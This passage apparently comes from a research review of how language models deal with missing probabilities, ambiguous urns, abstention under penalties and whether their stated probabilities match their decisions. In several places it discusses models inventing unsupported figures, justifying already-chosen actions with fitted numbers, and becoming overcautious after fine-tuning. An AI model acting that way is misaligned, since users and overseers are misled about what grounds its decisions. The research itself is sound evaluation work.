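where y is the number of eggs now, x₀ the number she started with and x₁ the number she ate. The problem is underspecified, which in their terms means that the given facts and constraints don't determine the value of y. Learning x₀ would settle it. The model sees a list of possible questions and has to pick one whose answer would make the problem solvable.

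A request that leaves out a needed fault rate is underspecified, because no reading of it supplies the number. This differs from ambiguity in wording, where a question has several readings and each has an answer. "Of which tribe was this chief?" is closer to ambiguity, since it can be answered for any particular chief.

The rollback example has the same structure as Janet's eggs. An agent that learned q, the share of faults among the unchecked releases, could work out the probability of a fault. Asking how many releases the engineers had checked wouldn't help, because that number is already in the record. To decide, though, the agent only needs to know whether q is above about 0.64, so asking whether most of the unchecked releases were faulty might be enough.

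The study tested models from 2024: GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They picked a correct question over 80% of the time in school mathematics problems, but less than half the time in logic puzzles and in planning problems about stacking blocks. The mathematics problems offered fewer than four choices on average, compared with about 38 for the logic puzzles and 46 for the planning problems, so some of the difference may come from the number of wrong options. Even so, Li, Kim and Wang found that models could solve the complete version of a problem and still fail to identify what was missing from the incomplete one.

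In the planning problems, the models also tended not to answer "not sure" when they could. This is early evidence that allowing models to express doubt may not be enough to get them to do it. All of these models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do much better. The test also told the model to choose a question, so a high score wouldn't show that it asks questions unprompted.

### Bets with unknown odds

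Ellsberg's urn problem is closer to the case of invented probabilities, because only the odds are missing from the description. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. A red ball from either urn won the same prize, for example $30, and a black ball won nothing. They varied the size of the prize and the order of the options.

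Tak and colleagues tested small open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. Most of the models chose the urn with known odds nearly every time, a preference the researchers describe as far stronger than the usual human one. The version of Olmo3-7B trained to follow instructions without step-by-step reasoning chose largely by the order of the options, so its roughly even split between the urns doesn't show how it handled unknown odds.

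Larger commercial models gave a similar result. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked several models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all gave the most common human answer to the urn question in all 100 trials. It was the only one of the six preference questions on which all four models did so. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the others in 2024, so these results too may not describe current models.

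Bini and colleagues call this answer "human-like" because it matches the typical human choice, but the term doesn't describe how often the models give it. People differ from one another, so a rate of 100% looks more like one stock answer repeated than like a sample of people. The models may have learned the answer from their training text, since many books and articles discuss Ellsberg's paradox and usually include the typical human answer.

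Some evidence also suggests that the choice depends on more than what the model knows about the urns. Tak and colleagues kept the information about the urns the same throughout, but altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B by adding a pattern they had linked to sadness. Both models then chose the known urn less often. When the researchers instead told Qwen3-4B to act sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often.

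### What an urn choice can show

If a model avoids the urn with unknown odds, that suggests its choices are sensitive to missing odds. But a model that made up a probability for that urn could also avoid it, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the model made one up.

Suppose a model assumes, for no good reason, that 40% of the balls in the unknown urn are red. If red wins, it will prefer the known urn, where the chance is 50%. Another model might assume that the chance is 50% in the unknown urn too. Both urns would then have the same expected value, and the model could choose the known one to break the tie. Neither choice violates the rules of expected value. The test in *Sparks of Rationality*, in which red always wins, can't distinguish these models from one that chooses without assuming a probability.

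Asking about both colours helps show whether a model has guessed a probability for the unknown urn. A model that assumes the urn is 40% red should avoid it when red wins and switch to it when black wins. Bini and colleagues based their question on the pair in Ellsberg's paper that covers both colours, and their four models did not switch. This rules out a fixed guess of 40% red, but the models could still have assumed a fifty-fifty split and used a tie-break to choose between the urns.

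A researcher could test for a tie-break by making the known urn slightly worse, with 22 balls of the winning colour out of 50, a 44% chance of winning. The table shows what four imaginary models would choose. Each cell gives the choice when red wins, followed by the choice when black wins.

| How the model treats the unknown urn | Known urn has 25 winning balls | Known urn has 22 winning balls | Uses a number for the unknown urn? |
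|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 40% red | Known, unknown | Known, unknown | Yes |
| Assumes 50% red and breaks ties towards the known urn | Known, known | Unknown, unknown | Yes |
| Goes by the worst possible mix | Known, known | Known, known | No |
| Suspects a trick and gives 40% to whichever colour wins | Known, known | Known, known | Yes |

The worse urn reveals the tie-break, but the last two models still make identical choices. One treats the odds as unknown and applies maximin. The other invents a probability of 40% and assigns it to a different colour when the prize changes. More bets could separate these two as well, but other combinations of guesses and rules would probably fit the new results.

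Varying the known odds is still useful because it shows how strongly a model avoids the unknown urn. *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs* (2025) uses a related method for verbal probabilities. Models choose between a bet with numerical odds and a bet with odds described in words, and the researchers use the choices to infer what number the words stand for. If a model prefers a 60% bet to a "likely" one but prefers the "likely" one to a 50% bet, it treats "likely" as a probability between 50% and 60%. An urn experiment could similarly estimate the known odds at which a model switches urns, though this number would be inferred from the model's choices rather than one the model wrote down and reasoned from.

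### Can many choices reveal the number?

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gives some reason to doubt that even several hundred choices would reveal the probabilities behind them. He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on two kinds of decision. In one, the model chose among urns with prizes from $0 to $3 and varying amounts of missing information about the odds. In the other, it chose which insurance claim to send for investigation, and the outcome depended on how many of two investigators agreed that the claim deserved it.

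Helzner wanted to know how closely a model's choices follow expected utility. He assumed that each option i has an expected utility ηᵢ for the model, and that the model chooses it with probability

P(i) = exp(αηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αηⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number α measures sensitivity to expected utility. If α is 0, the model chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. With two options whose expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.5, for example, an α of 20 means that the model picks the better one about 88% of the time.

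The formula assumes that the model has a definite probability for every outcome, so, as Helzner himself points out, the study does not test how models respond to unknown odds. A model that refused to assign a probability would still receive a value of α. The more useful result here is that the data gave reasonably informative estimates of α but little information about the probabilities and utilities that make up η. An option worth 0.3 to the model could combine a 50% chance with a prize of utility 0.6, or a 60% chance with a prize of utility 0.5. The 300 choices in each experimental condition were not enough to tell such combinations apart.

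### Looking at the reasoning

If choices don't reveal whether a model made up a number, we have to look at what it wrote. In Helzner's experiment, the models wrote a short assessment of each urn before choosing, including its payoff probabilities and how uncertain those probabilities were. These assessments would be worth reading because one about a very uncertain urn could say that the odds are unknown, give a range, or settle on a figure. For his statistical analysis, Helzner converted the assessments into lists of numbers that represent their overall meaning. That is sensible for estimating α, but it doesn't count the figures in the text.

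Bini and colleagues also asked the models to explain each choice in fewer than 50 words and to give a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score measures confidence in the choice, so a 0.9 beside "known urn" is not an estimate of the chance of drawing red. The explanations could be more informative, but the researchers classified the replies by the choices alone. A model that wrote "I assume 40% of the balls are red" and one that wrote "the odds are unknown" would both count as human-like if they chose the same urns.

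Tak and colleagues do print some reasoning in full, including an example in which Qwen3-8B lacks a figure it thinks it needs. The missing figure is an interest rate and not a probability, but the problem is similar. The model has to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, or answer that it is indifferent. It reasons that it could invest the $100 overnight, and asks itself what the interest rate is. The prompt doesn't give one, so the model tries out two. At 5% a day, the $100 would grow to $105 and the options would be equal. It calls this unrealistic and tries something lower:

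> if the daily interest rate is 0.05% (which is 6% annually)

At that rate, $100 becomes $100.05 by the next day, so the model concludes that waiting for the $105 is better. The conversion is wrong, since 0.05% a day compounds to about 20% a year, but the mistake doesn't change the choice.

Up to this point, the model has handled the missing rate well. It has presented both rates as hypothetical and found the threshold, 5% a day. Money invested at that rate would turn $100 into more than $5 billion within a year. Any realistic rate is far lower, so the exact figure doesn't matter, at least if the $105 is sure to arrive. But the model doesn't draw that conclusion. It keeps returning to the missing rate, writes that "without knowing the interest rate, it's hard to say", and finally answers "Indifferent".

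This is a single example from a small model, and the researchers chose it to illustrate the effects of emotional prompts, so it can't show how common such reasoning is. It does show that a model can recognise a missing figure, try out plausible values without presenting them as facts, and still make a poor decision. The model treated a settled choice as open, the opposite of the error caused by the invented 30% in the rollback example. The prompt had asked for the answer only, so a user who saw just the final reply would not know that the model had considered an interest rate.

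## Does having to act make models commit on too little evidence?

An agent may have to act without a known probability, and that pressure might lead it to claim more than its evidence supports. In most related experiments, however, the models could decline, and many answered anyway. A model commits when it chooses a substantive action or answer although it could have declined, deferred or asked a question.

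The rollback example helps distinguish the kinds of pressure that researchers have put models under. If a real fault would lose 1,000 units instead of 100, the stakes are higher and the decision threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.04. If the operator rules out an inspection by an engineer, the agent faces a forced choice between rolling back and leaving the release in place. If engineers had checked only 10 past releases instead of 45, there would be less evidence and the range of possible probabilities would be wider.

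A careful agent should respond differently to higher stakes, thin evidence and a forced choice. Higher stakes can justify a different action on the same evidence, and thin evidence is a reason to decline if declining does little harm. Under a forced choice, the agent has to act on whatever evidence it has, so acting is not a fault in itself, but giving an invented probability as a reason would be.

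### Questions nobody can answer

Over ten trading days a stock is about as likely to rise as to fall, and nobody can reliably tell which it will do. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, used this to write questions that a model ought to decline. The 40 cases, 20 rises and 20 falls, were all dated after the models' training data ended. The prompt cast the model as an analyst's assistant who could give the client a probability, search the web for information up to the present day, or tell the client that nobody could reliably predict the outcome.

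Each question came with three levels of evidence. At the lowest, the model saw only the question, and at the next, it also saw two prices. The highest level added a professional-looking panel of market indicators, such as measures of momentum and volatility. Across 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other developers, the commitment rate rose from 6.5% to 14.8% and then to 54.0%. When the panel was for a different asset, the rate fell to 3.5%, so the models weren't just reacting to a longer prompt.

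A model that declined everything would look perfect on these questions. Aggarwal therefore ran a second experiment, on cryptocurrency prices, sports fixtures and rainfall, that also included questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether a momentum indicator was above 42.6. The 12 models declined none of these 864 questions and made one mistake in the 859 they answered, so they could clearly read the data. On the unpredictable questions with the same kind of panel, they committed to a forecast about 42% of the time, even though the data couldn't support one.

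The rainfall questions are the weakest evidence here because their panel included a forecast chance of rain. Forecasts ten days ahead have some skill, so a model that repeated the figure may have been right to answer.

The models also differed widely in how often they answered. In the second experiment, GPT-5.4 answered every unpredictable question that came with a full panel, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered none. But Haiku answered 45.8% of the questions with full panels in another of Aggarwal's experiments, so a model's rate on one set of cases is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

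### Panels filled with the wrong numbers

A panel might raise commitment because it contains useful information or because it looks authoritative. To separate these explanations, Aggarwal replaced the figures with ones from other dates. In one version only the six technical indicators were wrong, and in another everything was wrong except the asset's name. The same 12 models saw 24 events in each version.

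| What the model saw | Commitment, all 12 models | Commitment, three Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| A few real figures | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full panel, indicators wrong | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Full panel, all figures wrong | 36.8% | 40.3% |

Aggarwal calls the 24.5% a baseline with no panel, but the prompt still included some prices, one momentum indicator and a measure of trading volume. Almost all of that 24.5% comes from three models that answered nearly everything. Four others never committed in any version, although one mostly gave unreadable replies. The rise from the baseline comes almost entirely from the three Claude models, so the average describes hardly any of the models well.

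The match between real and invented panels is less surprising than it sounds, because a model had little reason to treat them differently. Aggarwal made the invented panels consistent so that a model could not detect the swap, and the real figures didn't predict the outcome either. The result still shows that the effect doesn't require true data. In a further test with seven models, commitment rose with the number of indicators shown, from 0% with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

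The experimenter invented these numbers and the models took them as given. That is a different failure from making up a fault rate.

### Committing at close to fifty-fifty

Models can commit without inventing a confident probability, since the probabilities they gave with their answers were mostly close to 50%. The average distance from 50% rose from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel of evidence. Counting only answers at least 15 points from 50% lowers the commitment rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. In a separate run with six open-weight models and a mixed set of questions, the models reported almost no predictive edge in 89% of their commitments.

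The models' beliefs may have moved more than they appeared to. The prompt asked for a probability only when a model chose to answer, so the average for the bare questions is probably based on the few answers that models gave. In the test that varied the number of indicators, the models' ratings of their edge also rose, from 2.0 to 14.1.

The probabilities for the stock questions are only partly invented, because 50% is well supported, much as it is for a coin. The models' departures from 50% lack support, and they made the forecasts worse, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250 for answering 50% every time. The models agreed with one another 90% of the time within a case and tended to follow recent price movements, so the poor score may partly reflect the period that Aggarwal chose.

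A small departure from 50% can still change a decision. Suppose a trade wins or loses £100 and costs a £5 fee. With a 50% chance of winning, it loses £5 on average, and the decision threshold is 52.5%. At 57.7%, it appears to gain £10.40 on average. An unsupported 7.7 points would be enough to make the agent trade, even though 57.7% is not a confident forecast.

The models could always decline, and they did so far more often when the prompt told them to judge first whether anyone could know the answer. With the full panel, that instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

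Aggarwal also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, and it then committed on none of the original 40. Versions of this model were less restrained under a response format that left no room for reasoning, and often searched the web instead of declining, although no search could find the answer. One version, trained on slightly fewer cases, answered all 48 cryptocurrency and rainfall questions, with probabilities that were on average 18.5 percentage points away from 50%. This is the study's clearest example of a model giving confident figures without evidence. But the format required a figure, and the model's training examples had contained only 10% and 90%.

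### Taking away the grounds for a conclusion

In an accident investigation, unlike in the stock questions, more evidence often helps, and the investigator has to decide when there is enough. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, built 731 case files from official reports on transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects, and from records of server failures. The model starts with a few pieces of evidence and an index of the rest, and can request more over up to 15 turns. It then either closes the case by naming a cause or leaves it open and lists the missing evidence.

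In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb on two attempts and hit trees on the third. A later test found low compression in one engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. Official investigators left the cause of the power loss undetermined. Qwen3.5-9B, an untrained model with 9 billion parameters, treated the reading as proof of a serious engine defect and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash also closed the case, even though it wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined.

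To test whether such decisions depend on evidence, Bi and colleagues took cases with a supported conclusion and removed the items that supported it. A model might stop closing cases just because the file contained fewer items, so they also made a control version of each file with the same number of other items removed. The table gives the results for the 23 cases that came from official reports.

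| Model | Closed, control version | Closed, grounds removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 92.8% | 87.0% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 92.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 34.8% | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning | 52.2% | 26.1% | 26.1 |
| The same, after further reinforcement learning | 76.8% | 60.9% | 15.9 |

The untrained model closed as many cases without the grounds as with the complete file. GPT-6 Sol closed 19 of 23 cases with the complete file but only 8 without the grounds, though the comparison favours it. The researchers defined the grounds as whatever was cited in reference solutions that GPT-6 Sol had written earlier with the official findings in view. Another model might have reached the same conclusion from items still in the file. GPT-6 Sol also had only one attempt at each case.

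The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 545 of those solutions, including many that ended with the case still open. On 41 test cases that the official reports had left undetermined, the share it correctly left open rose from 18.7% to 93.5%. But the model also became too cautious, closing only 44.9% of the cases with a determined cause, down from 81.2%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for correctly deciding whether to close a case. This brought the share of determined cases it closed back to 81.2%, while it still left 85.4% of the undetermined cases open.

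As the table shows, the second stage made the model's decisions more accurate but less dependent on the grounds. A rule based only on which kind of agency wrote the report would have scored almost as well, so accuracy alone can't show that a model has weighed the evidence. The drops are also imprecise because they come from only 23 cases, though the fine-tuned model's response was larger across all 62 cases that the researchers altered, too.

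These investigators didn't have to give probabilities, so the closest thing to an invented number is a cause stated more firmly than the evidence in the file supports. GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, found such overstatement in 97% of the model's answers before fine-tuning and 35% after. Claude Sonnet 5, judging the same answers, found it in 81% and 11%. Fine-tuning mostly changed how much the model claimed, and hardly changed how often it named the right cause (54% before, 56% after).

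### Raising the price of a mistake

The stakes stayed the same in both of those studies. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) instead kept the questions fixed and changed the points. A prompt might offer 1 point for a right answer, −8 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering pays when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 8 > 0

or when p is above 8/9, about 89%. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the threshold is 1/9. A random guess among four choices is right 25% of the time, so under those points a model should always answer.

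The researchers tried this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, on graduate-level science questions. The models refused more as the penalty for mistakes rose, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of 8, they refused between 5% and 22% of the questions and lost between 2.5 and 3.2 points per question on average, whereas refusing everything would have scored 0. When they should always have answered, they still refused a few percent of the questions.

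The models did much better with a plain gamble, in which one of four boxes held a prize and the same points were at stake. With a penalty of 8, they declined to open a box at least 97% of the time. The researchers found expected-value calculations in 95 of the 100 gambling answers they read, but in only 4 of 100 answers to science questions. They concluded that the models could do the arithmetic but didn't combine it with the other skills the task required.

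The tasks also differ in whether they give the model a probability. The description of the boxes fixes the chance of winning at one in four, whereas a science question leaves the model to supply the chance that its own answer is right. In 96 of 100 cases, the models judged by intuition instead of supplying a probability and calculating from it. This suggests that these older models, at least, probably did not usually invent a probability and decide by it when none was given.

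Models sometimes produced a number and then didn't use it. In one example in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a model outputs a confidence of 0.95, which the prompt hadn't asked for, followed by the claim that the possible loss outweighs the gain. At that confidence, it should have answered, for an expected 0.55 points. The researchers counted calculations, not unrequested probabilities, so we don't know how many other answers contained one. Scores improved when the researchers asked for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate prompts, but the average on the science questions with a penalty of 8 was still −1.3.

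Later work reports similar results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models still rarely abstain as penalties rise, so their average scores become strongly negative. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models abstain. On questions that GPT-5-mini had always solved when the right answer was present, it picked a wrong answer 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time under penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. These similar rates are weaker evidence that models ignore the stakes than they seem, because a right answer was worth 4 points, which put the threshold for answering at only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that was sure it had found the answer should have chosen it under all three penalties.

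Models may also respond less to points in a prompt than to consequences they can recognise. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, health questions that lacked necessary information. The models gave inappropriately definite answers 73% to 96% of the time when nothing in the question suggested danger, and 5% to 36% of the time when the question was urgent. High stakes seem to have made the models more careful, the opposite of what we would expect if consequences pushed them to commit. But the urgent questions described different problems and contained warning signs that pointed towards a safe reply, such as seeking emergency care.

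### How the way out is offered

Models may rarely abstain even when they are allowed to. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained 20% of the time. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same.

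The models had little room to abstain more, since they already did so on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold. But the threshold also had little effect on several other models that abstained less often. The added line both named abstention as an option and restricted the form of the reply. Naming the option seems to have mattered more, since a request for brevity alone lowered abstention to 9%, while a line that only permitted abstaining raised it to 55%.

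Kim and Jung found a similar effect of wording in newer commercial models. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option in 31.2% of the cases it had originally solved when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and in 9.1% when the prompt also told it to abstain if no listed option was valid. In Aggarwal's pilot runs, adding an explicit "unknowable" option suppressed the effect of the market panels. How often a model commits may therefore depend as much on the responses the prompt offers as on the model's willingness to act on little evidence.

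### The comparison that is still missing

The studies vary different things, and most of them keep a way out available.

| Study | Evidence | Stakes | Option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal | Varied in amount and truth | No stated payoffs | Always available |
| Bi and colleagues | Grounds present or removed | No stated payoffs | Always available |
| *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* | Fixed | Varied | Absent only from prompts that also left out the points |
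| Kim and Jung | Fixed in the penalty tests | Varied | Always available, in different wordings |
| Handler and colleagues | Incomplete in the health questions above | Differed with the patient's problem | Always available |
| Moon | Fixed | Varied through the threshold | Named more or less clearly; one version forbade it |

Moon's version that forbade abstaining did force a choice, but Moon used it to find out what the models would answer, and nobody checked whether the models' reasons contained made-up figures. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, one prompt omitted both the refusal option and the points, so the results can't separate the effect of forcing a choice from the effect of changing the stakes.

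A researcher could isolate the effect of a forced, consequential choice by giving models the original rollback record, which is consistent with any fault rate from 5% to 60%, and never asking for a probability. Half the prompts would let the model hand the decision to an engineer for a small penalty, while the other half would require it to roll back the release or leave it in place. The prompts would otherwise be identical. The researcher would then compare the share of responses in each half that contain an invented fault rate.

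The researcher needs to vary the stakes separately, without changing the threshold. One way is to multiply all the losses by 1,000, so that a rollback loses 40,000 units and a real fault loses 100,000. The threshold would still be 0.4, so a change in behaviour could not be a sensible response to a new threshold. In the studies that varied points, by contrast, the threshold changed whenever the penalty did.

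Suppose, for illustration, that models invent a fault rate in 10% of responses when they can hand over a low-stakes decision and in 25% when they can't. Forcing the choice then adds 15 percentage points. If the figures for high-stakes decisions are 12% and 45%, forcing the choice adds 33 points, and the extra 18 come from the combination of high stakes and a forced choice.

The count should include responses in which the model hands the decision over. Otherwise, the results for the version that allows this would cover only the models that were willing to act, which may be the ones most inclined to make up a number. Another version, in which engineers had checked all 100 releases and found 30 faults, would show whether the scoring wrongly counts a supported 30% as invented.

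## Do stated probabilities drive the decisions?

In the rollback example, the agent wrote that the chance of a fault was about 30% and left the release in place. We can't tell from the reply whether it arrived at the 30% first and then compared it with the 40% threshold, or decided to leave the release in place and then wrote a number that fit.

The two accounts predict different responses to a change in payoffs. Suppose a rollback now loses 20 units instead of 40, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. The smaller loss is no evidence about whether the fault is real, so if the agent estimated the probability first, the estimate should stay near 30% and the agent should switch to rolling back. If the agent chose the action first and still leaves the release in place, its stated probability should fall below 20%, perhaps to 15%. A stated probability that moves with the payoffs is therefore a sign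 that the agent is justifying a choice it had already made, and an auditor could check an agent by making the same change.

The number and the action could also be unconnected, each a plausible reply to its own prompt. The agent might then keep giving 30% and leaving the release in place, even though that probability no longer justifies leaving it.

The closest experiments ask a model for a probability, usually in a separate conversation, and then check how well it fits the model's decisions.

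### Asking about the odds and the action separately

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in medical diagnosis. In one conversation, they asked a model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In another, they gave it the same patient and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The patients came from records of heart disease and diabetes, and from two expert-built Bayesian networks about children with fever or persistent crying. The models were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, all from 2025.

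The researchers didn't assume anything about how bad a missed disease or a false alarm was for the model. They asked whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its preferences, could hold the stated probabilities and make those choices. Such an agent leans towards actions with higher expected utility but may also act partly from habit or at random. Formally, it picks the chances q of taking each action so as to maximise

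Σₐ qₐUₐ − C(q)

where Uₐ is the expected utility of action a under its beliefs, and C is a penalty that can keep it from always taking the best action. Two conditions follow, and if the data break either one, no agent of this kind could hold the stated beliefs.

One condition is sufficiency, which means that once we know the stated probability, also knowing the decision shouldn't help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 and rules it out in 60. If 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 turn out to be ill, the 30% was perfectly calibrated, but the patients the model diagnosed were three times as likely to be ill as the others. An agent that really gave every patient a 30% chance could have separated them this well only by luck.

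The other condition is a form of monotonicity. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. If dₐ is how much more action a is worth if the patient is ill than if they are healthy, its average over the model's choices, Σₐ qₐdₐ, must never fall as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues searched for any values of dₐ that would satisfy this condition.

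All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the sufficiency test, but by widely varying amounts. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability cut the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The improvement was not clearly above zero in half of the combinations. The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with a weak version of the condition, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

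A model can fail the sufficiency test without holding a second, unspoken opinion. For example, a model that rounds 31% and 39% to 35% would fail because its decisions could still reflect the difference. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the failures, but recalibration can't restore detail lost to rounding. Passing doesn't prove much either. A model that gave random numbers and took random actions would pass the sufficiency test, and Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough liar could pass both tests.

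They also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. A patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The language models, including those that had done well on the decision tests, usually departed from this rule much further than an ordinary statistical model did. A model's stated probabilities can apparently be a fair guide to its decisions and still break the rules of probability.

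### Wrong numbers and ignored numbers

When a model's decision goes badly, the model may have given the wrong probability or may not have acted on the one it gave. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the losses from these two errors. The method needs a known true probability, so suppose that engineers had checked all 100 earlier releases in the rollback example and found 60 faulty. The chance of a fault is then 0.6, and leaving the release in place has an expected loss of 60, compared with 40 for a rollback.

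L(a) is the expected loss of action a at the true probability. The decomposition compares the action the model takes, the action its stated probability favours, and the best action.

Total regret = L(taken) − L(best)

Belief loss = L(favoured by stated probability) − L(best)

Optimisation residual = L(taken) − L(favoured by stated probability)

The last two always add up to the first. Here are four possible agents, all facing the same 0.6 chance of a fault and the threshold of 0.4:

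| Stated chance | Action it favours | Action taken | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Leave | Leave | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 70% | Roll back | Leave | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | Leave | Roll back | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 45% | Roll back | Roll back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents make the same mistake for different reasons, and better estimates would help only the first. The third acts well despite a bad estimate, so its residual is negative. The 45% estimate is also wrong, but it falls on the right side of the threshold.

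Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases with known outcomes. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case and for a decision under stated costs. They used nine sets of costs, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had no regret at any threshold, and neither did three other models at high reasoning effort. With three or five features, such models began to show some regret, mostly because their probabilities were wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even in the simplest tasks.

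A residual could mean that a model ignores its own probability or that it can't work out which action the probability favours. To help distinguish these, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. It chose the favoured action reliably with reasoning and 87% to 90% of the time without it, so some of its residual may come from difficulty with the costs.

The belief loss depends on what counts as the right probability. In the benchmark, the chance of the outcome depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompts didn't mention this. When the researchers scored the same answers against past cases with exactly the same features, the belief loss fell. So part of the apparent error was a disagreement about which past cases to count, as when choosing whether to use the overall rate or the rate by origin for late deliveries.

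Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for good decisions but not for accurate probabilities. Its decisions improved on artificial tables, hail forecasts and clinical notes, but its stated probabilities barely improved. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can decide well without relying on the probability it states.

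The order of the questions also affected the decisions. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B made better decisions when it had to state a probability first in the same conversation. The probabilities were no more accurate than before, so the gain came from how the model chose its action after stating one. For the model trained only on decisions, stating a probability first removed much of the benefit of the training. A number already in the text seems to affect the choice that follows.

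### When the payoffs change

A probability should stay the same when only the reward for stating it changes. Yamin and colleagues ran a small test of this by telling the models that a scoring rule would reward accurate probabilities. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the question, while Llama's changed substantially more.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, varied the payoffs of the decisions. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out which of them is the werewolf. Three questions were about how likely something was, and the other 13 required a decision.

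Most of the decisions came with a threshold, given in the prompt in one of three ways. For a threshold of 20%, the prompt contained an instruction to act if the probability was above 20%, a statement that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or a bet that won four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. The three are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the average result.

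The researchers then looked for a single hidden number z for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and assumed that it is related to each decision by

log[P(act)/(1 − P(act))] = α + β log[z/(1 − z)]

Each question has its own α and β, and each case has its own z. A model is equally likely to act or not when log[z/(1 − z)] equals −α/β, so that value of z is the threshold its choices imply. If α were 2.2 and β were 2, for example, the implied threshold would be about 25%. If the prompt had told the model to act above 10%, that threshold would be far too high.

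For the most capable models, the researchers could infer a belief from the probability questions and use it to rank cases by how the model would decide. They could also do the reverse, and roughly 80% to 95% of the rankings were correct. A single stated probability from these models had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of their other answers combined. GPT-5.6 Terra's implied thresholds were also close to the ones in its instructions. Those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off and depended on the wording. Weaker models often required a higher probability to place a bet than to take an equivalent action, though Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this.

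The results for strong models are what we would expect if the models settled on a probability before deciding, since one belief fits all the decisions and the actions change with the payoffs. But the models stated their probabilities in separate replies, to prompts without payoffs, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stated different probabilities when they had a decision to justify.

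Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that decisions followed stated probabilities, in this case a model's estimate of its own chance of success. They offered each model a series of nine programming jobs, chosen so that it could do about half of them. For each job, the model estimated its chance of success and either declined the job or accepted it, winning $1 if its program worked and losing $1 if it didn't.

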